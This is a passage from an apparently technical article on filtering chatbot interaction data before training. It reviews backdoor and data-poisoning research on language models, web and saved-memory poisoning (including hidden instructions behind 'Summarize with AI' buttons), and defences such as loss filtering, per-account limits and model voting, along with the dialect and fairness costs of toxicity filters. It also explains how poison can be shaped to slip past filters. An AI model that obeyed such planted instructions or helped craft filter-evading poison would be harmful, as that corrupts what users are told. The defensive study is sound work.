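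The threshold of 250 does not hold for every backdoor. *SilentCall* (2026) tested a backdoor that makes a model secretly use a tool, across 161 training runs on Qwen3-4B. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up almost half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but this more complicated behaviour took more of them.

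Later training may also weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued to train a poisoned model on clean text, a backdoor that made it switch from English to German slowly faded. They didn't check whether backdoors survive the whole process that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) followed a 4-billion-parameter model through fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. At the two lowest poisoning rates, 0.01% and 0.0005%, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts by the end. These were single runs, so chance may have affected the figure.

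### False text on the web and in saved memory

A person can also try to poison a model without an account, by putting false text where AI companies collect training data. Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026, asks website owners to link to pages of subtly faulty code, hoping that companies will train on them. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites, publishes a huge number of articles that few people read, and several research groups suspect that it writes them for AI systems.

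Reports that such a campaign "worked" often involve a chatbot's search tool. Many chatbots look up web pages while they answer, and a false page can mislead them without changing their weights. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots had repeated the Pravda network's false claims about a third of the time. Several cited the network's articles, so they had evidently found them by searching, which isn't evidence that any model had trained on them. Poison Fountain's existence shows what its founders intend, but not whether any model has become worse at coding.

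Misleading a search tool takes much less text than poisoning a model through its training data. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of attacks, cites an experiment in which five false documents per question misled a document-retrieval system more than 90% of the time. A tester can check whether a false claim came from search or training by asking the same question with search switched off. Dates also help, because a claim that appears in a chatbot's answers a day after publication can't have passed through a training cycle that takes months. The repair depends on the source, since removing a false page from the search results fixes the answers that relied on it, while a poisoned model needs further training.

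False text can still get into training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies people who add text to other people's web pages, and concludes that enough of it could end up in pretraining data to be a practical threat. Languages with little text online, such as Kazakh, are more exposed because an attacker's text competes with far fewer genuine pages than it would in English. Open datasets are also easier targets because their creators publish the sources and filters they use. According to the survey, an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large set of captioned images, for about $60. Both results concern what gets into a dataset, and neither shows that a poisoning campaign has changed a released model.

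Saved memory is another target. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The instructions told a visitor's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If a hotel owner did this, the false note would directly affect only that visitor, unlike a poisoned training example. But it could affect everyone if the model recommended the hotel because of the note, the visitor pressed thumbs-up, and the provider trained on the conversation. To catch this, a filter needs access to the saved notes in the model's input as well as the messages.

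### Removing unusual or repeated examples

If a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough, a filter has to be judged by how many it leaves. Suppose an attacker needs 250 in the training set. The number to supply is then

250 / (1 − recall),

which is 2,500 against a filter that removes 90% of poison and 25,000 against one that removes 99%.

Outlier filters rely on poisoned data looking different from the rest. One measure of this difference is perplexity, which is high when a language model gives a text a low probability. *BhashaGuard* (2026) uses perplexity to protect Hindi text classifiers, removing training examples that score far above known clean text. Developers don't need to know the trigger to use this filter. Gemma-2B worked best for detecting one type of trigger and LLaMA-2 for the other, so a developer might use both. However, these classifiers only sort text into categories,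 and a poisoned chat can be fluent, with a false sentence such as "It's 6 p.m. in Almaty" being as probable as the true one.

Duplicate detection flags examples that are too similar, on the assumption that attackers reuse their text. It would catch a careless attacker, but when Hillel and colleagues varied the wording of the attacker's messages, the attack worked at least as well as with a single wording. A filter that compares meanings could group the variants together, although it would also group messages from many honest users correcting the same mistake.

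Attackers who know about a filter can design poison to pass it. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) showed this for five filters that remove anomalous examples before training. Existing attacks, which took no account of filters, failed against them. The researchers then built new attacks by placing poisoned examples close together, so that none looked isolated, and by searching for the most damaging examples that would still score below a filter's threshold. With 3% poison, the error rate rose from 3% to 24% on a spam-detection dataset and from 12% to 29% on film reviews.

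These were simple linear classifiers, and the attacker knew the clean training data, the test questions and the training procedure, which outsiders rarely know. A duplicate detector, which was not among the five filters, might also have flagged the tight clusters. Still, the main lesson has held for newer models. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), filters that removed every example of a cruder backdoor caught less than 6% of a subtler poison, even when given a full description of the attack. The effect of the subtler poison depended on its share of the data, which was not true of the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted. Adding clean examples should therefore weaken it.

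### Removing examples that surprise the model

Another filter uses the model's own loss, which measures how badly it predicts the target answer:

loss = −log *p*(answer).

One defence is to remove the training examples with the highest loss, on the assumption that poisoned answers contradict what the model learns from the rest of the data. An answer to which the model assigns a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.02 has a loss of about 3.9.

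In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) added 100 wrongly labelled examples to a training set of roughly 5,000 to make a 3-billion-weight model treat any text that mentioned James Bond as positive. The model then misjudged 92.8% of negative texts that mentioned him. As a defence, they removed the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss after two passes through the data. This got rid of half the poisoned examples, but only about one in six of the examples removed was poisoned. After retraining, the model misjudged 35.2% of those negative texts, and its accuracy on ordinary examples was 3% lower.

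Filtering out half of the poison would have meant discarding 22.4% of all the data before any fine-tuning, but 53.2% after six passes, because by then the model had learned the poison and no longer assigned it a low probability. Stopping training after two passes worked better than the filter. It cut the errors to 21.4%, but also lowered accuracy by 4.5%.

Koh and colleagues showed that an attacker can choose poisoned examples that have a low loss. When the attacker poisons through ratings, the loss is low almost automatically, because the attacker rewards answers that the model has just given. A false answer that the model gives half the time has a loss of only about 0.7.

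The filter may even remove true user corrections and keep false ones, because a model that learned the old time zone gives the true correction a lower probability than the false one. Stopping training early would also prevent the model from learning many true corrections, as it did with new facts in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment. Wan and colleagues tested a model from an older family, so their results are weak evidence of how well the filter would work on a current chatbot.

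### Tracing a behaviour to its training examples

Data attribution starts from a behaviour the developer has already noticed, such as a sudden tendency to recommend one hotel. It estimates how each training example changed the model's weights and compares that with the change that would make the behaviour more likely. A common score is the cosine of the angle between the two changes, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The developer can then inspect the highest-scoring examples and remove them.

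Nobody knows which examples in a real training set caused a behaviour, so researchers test methods for tracing it by planting examples that cause it. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) does this with three chat models of 7 to 8 billion weights. The planted examples contain harmful material, a backdoor or contaminated facts, and a good method should rank them above all the others.

A high score on such a test can be misleading. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer one made-up word with another, by giving a bonus to some of its early answers. About 40% of the answers that attribution methods flagged had received the bonus, compared with 9% for a random choice. But ranking the training steps by how much the weights changed, without looking at the behaviour, did about as well. The methods had mostly identified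 when the model was learning something, and they couldn't identify which answers in those steps had taught it the made-up word.

Scoring each answer separately was unreliable. One method scored between 0.45 and 0.63 across five sets of answers, where 0.5 is chance. Two sets from the same trained model scored 0.62 and 0.53. A narrower comparison of the made-up word with the places where it occurred in the model's answers gave the expected result in all three training runs.

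The most convincing evidence came from removing the suspected cause and training again. In an earlier, closely similar set-up, leaving out the rewarded answers reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while leaving out the same number of other answers had no effect. Retraining is practical for a model this small, but a provider with a large model could do it only to test a few serious suspicions.

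Attribution also assumes that a small part of the data causes the behaviour. Nautiyal cites work by Blank and colleagues that found sycophancy spread so widely through a preference dataset that a filter couldn't remove it without losing much of the data. An attacker might copy that pattern by spreading a weak signal over many ordinary-looking ratings. Nautiyal's experiment was a small study by one researcher and didn't include an attacker who tried to hide.

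### Limiting what each account can contribute

A developer can limit how many training examples each account supplies without having to recognise which examples are poisoned. If the limit is five, an attacker who needs 250 poisoned examples must use 50 accounts. With a limit of one, the attacker needs 250 accounts, and with a limit of 100, only three.

A limit on examples per account works better if the provider also trains on a random sample of its chats. Suppose the provider accepts at most five examples from each account, then randomly selects one in a hundred of those for training. To get 250 poisoned examples into training, an attacker would have to supply about 25,000, which takes 5,000 accounts. With random sampling but no limit, the attacker would still need about 25,000 examples but could submit them all from one account.

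All this assumes that creating many accounts is hard. Koh and colleagues point out that injecting data can be as easy as creating a new account. If each account needs a phone number that costs a dollar, the 50 accounts cost $50, which a hotel would readily pay. With 200 accounts and a limit of five examples per account, the hotel owner could supply 1,000 examples, about the number at which the backdoor in *SilentCall* began to work reliably. Reliability scores for users might expose some of these accounts.

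These numbers are calculated from thresholds found in experiments where the researchers inserted the poison themselves. Neither Souly and colleagues nor Hillel and colleagues spread it across accounts with a limit on how much each could contribute.

### Voting among separately trained models

The last defence gives a guarantee. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe it for classifiers:

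1. Assign each training example to one of several parts by a fixed rule that depends only on the example.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Have all the models answer the question, and use the answer with the most votes.

A poisoned example goes into only one part, so it can corrupt at most one model. In the worst case, that model switches its vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. The number of poisoned examples that can't change the winner is therefore

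(winner's votes − runner-up's votes − 1) / 2, rounded down.

Suppose 100 models vote on the time in Almaty, 70 for 5 p.m. and 30 for 6 p.m. The formula gives 39 / 2, rounded down to 19. After 19 poisoned examples, the vote is at worst 51 to 49, so the true answer, 5 p.m., still wins. A twentieth could produce a tie, which the tie-breaking rule would decide. Altering an existing example counts as two changes because it removes one example and adds another, possibly in a different part.

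The guarantee holds against any attack that keeps the number of poisoned examples within the limit. The drawback is that each model learns from only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on image classifiers. For handwritten digits, at least half of the test images were safe against more than 500 added or removed training examples, but for a harder set of photographs, at least half were safe against only nine.

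Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extended the method to language models, which have to vote on one token after another. They split 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 sets of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B on each set. In the median case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the group choose a particular wrong tool. The group picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Answering took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 when a single processor ran the models in turn. Running them all at once would avoid the delay but require far more hardware.

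For ordinary chat answers, the guarantee is much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker also trained groups of 20 models on Anthropic's public preference data. With simple voting and one poisoned example, only about the first six tokens of an answer were guaranteed not to change. With nine poisoned examples, the guarantee covered less than one token on average. Ruling out a specific harmful answer was easier, because the attacker would have to gather votes for exactly those words.

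In practice, voting worked against more poison than the guarantee covers. The researchers changed 10% of the preference data to make the models bring up a chosen subject. Voting nearly eliminated the effect, although 10% is far too much poison for any guarantee with 20 models. The table shows the most successful attack on each model.

| Model | Subject | Success against one model | Success against a vote of 20 |
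|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Tesla | 48.9% | 5.7% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Immigration | 40.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemma2-2B | Tesla | 13.3% | 1.1% |

The attack came from earlier work and wasn't designed to beat a vote, so an attacker who planned for one might do better once the number of poisoned examples exceeds the guaranteed limit. The models were also small. Running 20 copies of a large chatbot for every answer would cost a company about 20 times as much as running one, and the formula requires at least 501 copies to withstand 250 poisoned examples.

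A developer could strengthen the guarantee by assigning all of an account's examples to the same part. With the same 70–30 vote, 19 accounts couldn't change the winner, however many examples each supplied. The guarantee still wouldn't cover an attack as large as the hotel owner's, which used two hundred accounts.

The rule that stops a few false reports from changing the vote also stops a few correct ones. If five users report that Kazakhstan has changed its clocks, their corrections reach at most five of the 100 models, so the other 95 still output 6 p.m.

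## What filtering costs in coverage and fairness

Suppose two groups of users each send a chatbot 10,000 messages, of which 5% are harmful. A filter catches 90% of the harmful messages from both groups, but it wrongly removes 2% of the first group's harmless messages and 8% of the second's.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages removed | 450 | 450 |
| Harmful messages kept | 50 | 50 |
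| Harmless messages removed | 190 | 760 |
| Harmless messages kept | 9,310 | 8,740 |
| Share of all messages removed | 6.4% | 12.1% |
| Share of removed messages that were harmful | 70% | 37% |

The filter discards four times as much good data from the second group, although it misses the same number of harmful messages from each group. A developer who looked only at the total would see a false rejection rate of 5% and would not see the difference between the groups.

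### Where to set the threshold

The table shows what might happen to the same two groups if the filter's threshold were higher or lower. The middle row shows the filter described above, and the other figures are invented.

| Threshold | Harmful messages kept from each group | Harmless messages removed, first group | Harmless messages removed, second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 150 | 38 | 190 |
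| 0.8 | 50 | 190 | 760 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 475 | 1,710 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 catches 30 more harmful messages from each group, but it also removes another 285 harmless messages from the first group and another 950 from the second. Some developers accept such a trade-off. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a website blocklist that included many harmless sites because its developers chose thresholds that favoured recall over precision, to make the trained models less harmful.

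A developer could set the threshold at 0.9 for the second group and 0.8 for the first. Each group would then lose 190 harmless messages, but 150 harmful ones from the second group would stay in the data, compared with 50 from the first. Separate thresholds only move the inequality from harmless messages removed to harmful messages kept. A filter that judged the second group's messages more accurately could reduce both kinds of error.

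"Fair" can mean that the filter removes the same share of each group's messages, makes errors at the same rates for both groups, or has the same precision for both (the share of removed messages that are harmful). These aims conflict when a larger share of one group's messages is harmful. Suppose two groups each send 10,000 messages, and 5% of the first group's and 10% of the second's are harmful. In both groups, the filter catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly removes 2% of harmless ones. It removes 640 messages from the first group, with 70% precision, and 1,080 from the second, with 83% precision. Making the removal rates equal could mean deleting another 440 messages from the first group, at least 390 of them harmless, because only 50 harmful ones remain.

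Error rates are the most useful of the three for training data because they measure how much good data each group loses and how much bad data stays. Removal rates are easier to calculate, since nobody has to judge the messages, and they make up much of the published evidence. A large gap in removal rates is a reason to look for errors but doesn't prove there are any.

### Word lists

The simplest filters remove any text that contains a listed word. The best-studied example was used to create C4, a collection of English web pages from April 2019 that several large models were trained on. The list came from a search engine project, where it was meant to keep obscene words out of search suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without this filter.

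The list removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, probably because a long page is more likely to contain a listed word. The same would apply to long conversations. When the researchers sorted 100,000 removed pages by topic, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. In a small sample of removed pages, 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were harmless. Most of these removals were therefore correct, but the list also removed discussions of subjects such as same-sex marriage.

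The word list used to filter C4, a collection of web pages, removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. A statistical model trained on tweets guessed each page's dialect from its words. These rates don't show how many of the removed pages were harmless. The word list wasn't the main reason C4 had so little African American English. The dialect made up 0.07% of the final collection, and without the list it would still have been only about 0.11%. *Data Caricatures* (2025), which tested 16 filters, also found that filtering lowered the dialect's share of C4.

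Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested seven filters on web pages from August 2024. They matched people named on those pages to a database that records their gender and origin, then counted how many mentions each filter removed. "Post-colonial" here covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
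|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hate-speech word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Toxicity classifier (Perspective) | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Toxicity classifier (fastText) | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Toxicity classifier (profanity-check) | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality classifier (Wikipedia) | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
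| Quality classifier (pages shared on Reddit) | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The word lists and two of the toxicity classifiers removed more mentions of women, while the quality classifiers removed more mentions of men. The developers probably intended some of the removals, since pornographic actor was the occupation that the filters removed most often among Western women. The study also counts the people whom the pages mention rather than the people who wrote them, so it provides little evidence about whose writing the filters remove.

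The classifiers differed in what they flagged as harmful. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that fastText flagged. A developer's choice of classifier therefore determines which kinds of harm are removed and whose data is lost.

### Quality classifiers and language filters

Developers train a quality classifier to distinguish texts they consider good, such as Wikipedia articles, from ordinary web pages, then use it to remove pages that aren't similar enough to the good texts. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the classifier that OpenAI used for GPT-3 and ran it on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers.

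Schools in urban, wealthier and better-educated areas scored higher, but each factor had a modest effect. A doubling of local home values was associated with an increase of one percentage point in the average score. The combined effect can be larger. The researchers estimate that a school in an entirely urban county where 60% of adults have degrees, with nearby homes worth four times as much, would score about 11 points higher than a school in an entirely rural county where 20% of adults have degrees. All the factors together explained only about 14% of the variation between schools.

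An article's subject mattered more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by five points, and doubling the length raised it by nine. A filter like this would probably give chat messages low scores, because they are short and full of "I" and "you".

The classifier gave similar scores to articles from reliable and unreliable news sites, so a high score did not indicate accuracy. Stranisci and Hardmeier's results suggest that such filters don't remove much harmful content either. Their Wikipedia-based classifier kept 85% of all sentences but more than 90% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful, so these sentences made up a larger share of the data after filtering.

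*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) used people's descriptions of themselves on 10.3 million websites to see whose pages ten filters would remove. Dropping the 10% of pages that one version of the GPT-3 classifier scored lowest removed 33% of home inspectors' pages. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score lower, though the relationship was weak. Contrary to the expected pattern, most filters favoured individuals over organisations, and a country's wealth had no significant effect on its pages' scores.

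Four of the filters checked whether a page was in English. One of these filters was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe. Some pages failed because they contained local names, and others because they mixed English with another language. A message from a user in Almaty who writes a sentence in English and then adds a remark in Kazakh could fail for the same reason. Dialects can also cause errors. According to *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), common language classifiers are more likely to mistake African American English for another language.

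### Toxicity classifiers and dialect

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) directly measured whether classifiers are wrong more often about one group, which removal rates can't show. They trained the classifiers on two collections of tweets labelled by paid workers.

| Error | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| First collection: wrongly called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
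| Second collection: wrongly called abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Second collection: wrongly passed as acceptable | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The last row shows the opposite error. The second classifier passed nearly a third of the white-aligned tweets that workers had labelled hateful, abusive or spam. Used as a filter, it would remove too few white-aligned tweets and too many from the other group.

The problem was not visible in overall accuracy. The first classifier correctly classified 94.3% of the tweets in African American English and 87.5% of the white-aligned ones. Workers had probably labelled most of the African American English tweets offensive, so a classifier that nearly always output "offensive" would usually match their labels. Those labels were themselves doubtful, so the true error rates could be even higher.

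These classifiers are old and simple, but newer tests have found similar gaps. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used public classifier, and found that it scored African American English as 1.8 times more toxic on average than standard English. Ghimire considers the biased score harmful in itself, but is more concerned that people set a seemingly neutral threshold that turns the score into unequal treatment. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of automated moderation, cites research by Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber that found this bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

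A language model used as the filter may avoid some of these errors, but it can also be too sensitive. In *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025), GPT-4o mini sometimes labelled mild expressions such as "shut up" as toxic. That study didn't compare dialects.

### What happens to the trained model

Losing a group's text matters most if the model then serves that group worse. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues tested this in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 after removing pages that the Perspective classifier scored above a toxicity threshold, then had each model continue the same harmless opening 25 times and checked whether any continuation was toxic.

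| Threshold | Pages kept | Openings with at least one toxic continuation |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% |

Removing the first 15% of pages brought most of the benefit. Keeping 22% of the pages instead of 57% lowered the toxicity rate by only three points. With the strictest filter, the model also predicted text only about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Part of that decline may come simply from having less data, although the researchers saw no signs that the smaller datasets caused overfitting.

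Filtering made predictions worse for every group, but more so for text about women than about men, and more for African American English than for white-aligned English. The unfiltered model had predicted sentences about actors and actresses equally well, so the filter created the gender gap. Yet when the opening was in African American English, human raters found the filtered model's continuations less toxic, with an average score of 0.02 compared with 0.11 for the unfiltered model.

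Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same kind of damage in GPT-2. Only one of their four methods filters training data, by fine-tuning the model on comments that people had labelled harmless. The others change how the model generates text. They measured the effect on prediction for three of the methods, and all three made the model disproportionately worse at predicting harmless tweets in African American English and tweets that mentioned minorities. Fine-tuning was the only method that crowdworkers did not rate as making the model less fluent.

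Loosening a filter can hurt the group that loses more harmless data to it, because the harmful examples it lets through may also harm that group most. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, added a small amount of toxic data to the training of LLaMA models. The models' answers to African American English became significantly more toxic, while their answers to standard English changed little.

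### From web pages to users

None of these studies filtered a chatbot's interaction data, so the gaps there may differ in size. The same causes are present, though, because developers use the same kinds of classifier on chats, and people write to a chatbot in the dialects they use elsewhere.

User-level filters can widen the gaps. Suppose that each user in the two groups described at the start sends 20 harmless messages and that the filter's errors are independent.

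| Rule | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Remove each flagged message | 2% of harmless messages lost | 8% of harmless messages lost |
| Remove the user after two flags | 6% of users lost | 48% of users lost |
| Remove the user after one flag | 33% of users lost | 81% of users lost |

For BlenderBot 3x, Meta discarded the positive examples from anyone who had written unsafe messages. If a filter using a rule like this mistook a dialect for unsafe language, its errors would cluster among the users who write most heavily in that dialect. Fewer people would lose their data than if the errors were spread evenly, but they would be the people from whom the model could learn the most about the dialect.

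Removing a user also removes everything else that person contributed. Suppose 1,000 conversations about Almaty include 50 in Kazakh, 40 from one teacher. If the filter removes the teacher, the collection shrinks by 4% but loses 80% of its Kazakh conversations. It also loses the teacher's opinion of the clock change and any corrections about the time. If this happens in every update cycle, the model may gradually get worse at Kazakh.

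Ordinary selection rules can have the same effect, even when they aren't meant to judge anyone's behaviour. RLHI, which rewrites answers using follow-ups, kept only English conversations, users with at least three conversations, and cases in which the original answer was long. These rules would exclude the teacher, a tourist with one question, and anyone who wanted a quick fact. Each rule had a practical reason, but together they select frequent English-speaking users who get long answers.

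### Whether to keep some bad data

Removing all bad data may make a model harder to correct later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that a model needs some toxic text in its training data to develop a clear internal representation of toxicity, which developers can then suppress.

The researchers first tested the idea in a tiny network that had to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions. Each pattern corresponds to a direction, and 12 directions in four dimensions must overlap. The researchers measured a pattern's overlap as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other pattern's. Rare patterns overlapped more than common ones, and adding examples of a rare pattern reduced its overlap. If toxicity shares a direction with harmless subjects, suppressing toxicity will also damage the model's representation of those subjects.

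For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on a fixed amount of C4 plus text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan ranged from 0% to 25%. They then used steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from the direction associated with toxicity while it writes. The table compares the model trained without 4chan with the one trained on 10% 4chan, the share that worked best. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

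| Training data and steering | Toxicity of answers (0–100) | Prediction error on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| C4 only, no steering | 41.4 | 2.60 |
| C4 only, weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 |
| C4 only, strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, no steering | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 3.23 |

The 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model at first, but it became the less toxic of the two even when it was steered weakly and the clean model strongly. The weak steering also did less damage to its predictions. After preference tuning, the 4chan model also had a lower toxicity score than the clean one (27.5 versus 38.9). After supervised fine-tuning, the difference was small (37.6 versus 39.3).

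The benefit depends on a later step that suppresses the toxicity. User data often enters during fine-tuning or preference tuning, when few later steps remain. A developer who rewarded abusive answers at that stage would be teaching the behaviour that steering or preference tuning is supposed to remove. The experiment also used only one small model and measured toxicity with the Perspective classifier, which has its own dialect bias. A model may need to see insults to recognise them, but the experiment didn't test whether it also benefits from learning false claims, such as "6 p.m." as the time in Almaty.

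The strongest evidence for removal concerns dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering text about biological threats out of pretraining data made models resist later attempts to teach them the subject. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes filtered models with 6.9 billion weights that still resisted after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of such text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and found that filtering became more effective as models grew. Their largest models needed 7,000 times as much computation to reach a given level in medicine when the data was filtered.

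These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues. *Deep Ignorance* cites experiments in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to attack, and suggests that filtering is better at keeping harmful knowledge out of a model than at preventing harmful behaviour. A model that has never read a technical procedure can't easily work it out, but it can produce an insult from ordinary words. By this reasoning, a developer should remove a user's instructions for making a weapon but could keep an abusive message if the model's reply handles it well.

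Evidence on filtering for general quality is mixed. In *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), the stricter of two classifiers kept 137 billion words of Arabic, compared with 171 billion for the other, and the model trained on the smaller set was more accurate. In *FineVision* (2025), which covers training data with images and text, removing examples that a model had rated as low quality didn't help. *FineVision* also cites a study in which keeping only English captions raised scores on Western-centred tests but harmed performance for poorer groups, a harm that a single benchmark average could hide.

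### Alternatives to deletion

A developer who doubts a filter's judgement can do something less final than deleting the example.

| Treatment | What it preserves | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the example | Nothing | Losing accurate content along with the harmful part |
| Delete only the harmful words | The rest of the text | Changing the meaning of what remains |
| Label it as harmful | The whole text | The model learns the content and ignores the label |
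| Give it less weight | The whole text, with less influence | Harmful examples keep some influence |
| Rewrite it | Most of the information | Losing the user's dialect or meaning |
| Send it to a reviewer | Whatever the reviewer approves | Cost, loss of privacy, the reviewer's own bias |

Rathi and Radford found that removing individual tokens suppressed medical knowledge as effectively as removing whole documents, with less harm to other abilities. The method suits long answers with one bad passage, but it works badly on quotations. Cutting the insult out of "My guide said all the drivers here are thieves, which is nonsense" also loses the speaker's rejection of it.

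Labelling has had uneven results. Li and colleagues tested two versions, which attached either a toxicity score or a sentence such as "This is a toxic post" to each training text. The developer then asks the trained model for text with the harmless label. On one test, the two versions lowered toxicity from 41.4 to 22.0 and 19.0, but on another only from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, Meta detected toxic text for Llama 3 without removing it and used the information later in development.

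Lower weights make both kinds of error less severe. If the filter at the start gave flagged messages a quarter of their normal weight instead of deleting them, the second group's 760 harmless messages would count as 190. But its 450 flagged harmful messages would also count as about 113, on top of the 50 that the filter missed. Lower weights therefore suit doubtful cases such as rudeness better than clear falsehoods or poisoned data. GPT-3's developers used a related method with their quality classifier, giving low-scoring pages a smaller chance of selection instead of excluding them all.

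A language model that rewrites training data can turn "It's been 5 since the change" into a complete statement, but it may also turn a dialect into standard English without being asked. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) is named after this problem. The rewritten data would keep the user's facts, but a model trained on it would learn nothing about how the user writes. A developer can reduce this loss by rewriting only the target answer, not the user's message.

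Reviewers can make the same mistakes as the classifiers that learn from their labels, but better instructions help. Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone, scoring "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. The average score was 0.55, but it fell to 0.44 when workers were told the dialect. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and a lower score isn't necessarily more accurate, so reviewers who speak the dialect would still be better.

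### Auditing a filter

An audit can begin with what the filter rejected. Dodge and colleagues grouped removed pages by topic and then read samples. They found medical and legal pages, which a count of removals would not have shown. A provider could remove personal details from rejected chats, group and sample them the same way, and ask reviewers who know the relevant language to judge them.

Suppose reviewers read 200 rejected messages from each of the two groups. They should find about 59 harmless ones from the first group and 126 from the second. To estimate error rates, the developer scales these up to all the rejected messages and uses

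false rejection rate ≈ harmless messages removed / (harmless messages removed + all messages kept).

This gives 190 / 9,550, or 2%, for the first group and 760 / 9,550, or 8%, for the second. The formula treats every kept message as harmless, which is close enough when harmful ones are rare. To measure false acceptances, reviewers must also read kept messages. Because few of these are harmful, it is better to oversample those that scored just below the threshold and adjust the estimate accordingly.

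If the provider doesn't know which group its users belong to, it can run matched pairs through the filter, such as the same request in two dialects. In an example from Sap and colleagues, Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing, a score of 95%. A filter with a threshold of 80% would keep the first and remove the second. Pairs like this show that a filter treats dialects differently, but not how many real messages it removes.

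The most informative test is to train one model on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data, then compare them for each group. A third model, trained after removing the same number of examples at random, would show how much of the change comes from having less data. The comparison should include accuracy in each language and dialect, as well as toxicity.

Prediction error alone can miss serious damage. Welbl and colleagues proved a limit for filters that block a model's finished answers. If such a filter lets through at least a share ε of the answers, the error per token on a text of *n* tokens can rise by at most

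−ln(ε) / *n*.

If a filter may block 99% of answers and a text has 100 tokens, the measured error can change by at most 0.046. A filter could therefore block nearly every answer that mentions women and hardly change the measured error. The researchers warn that filters on training data may hide damage in a similar way.

Automatic toxicity scores also become less reliable. After strong filtering, human raters found that most of the answers Perspective scored as very toxic were harmless, and many of the errors involved the word "gay". People therefore need to read some of the answers. A provider can save money by running the comparison on small models, but Rathi and Radford found that filtering had more effect on larger ones, so a small trial may underestimate what the full-sized model will lose.

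## Filtering through repeated updates

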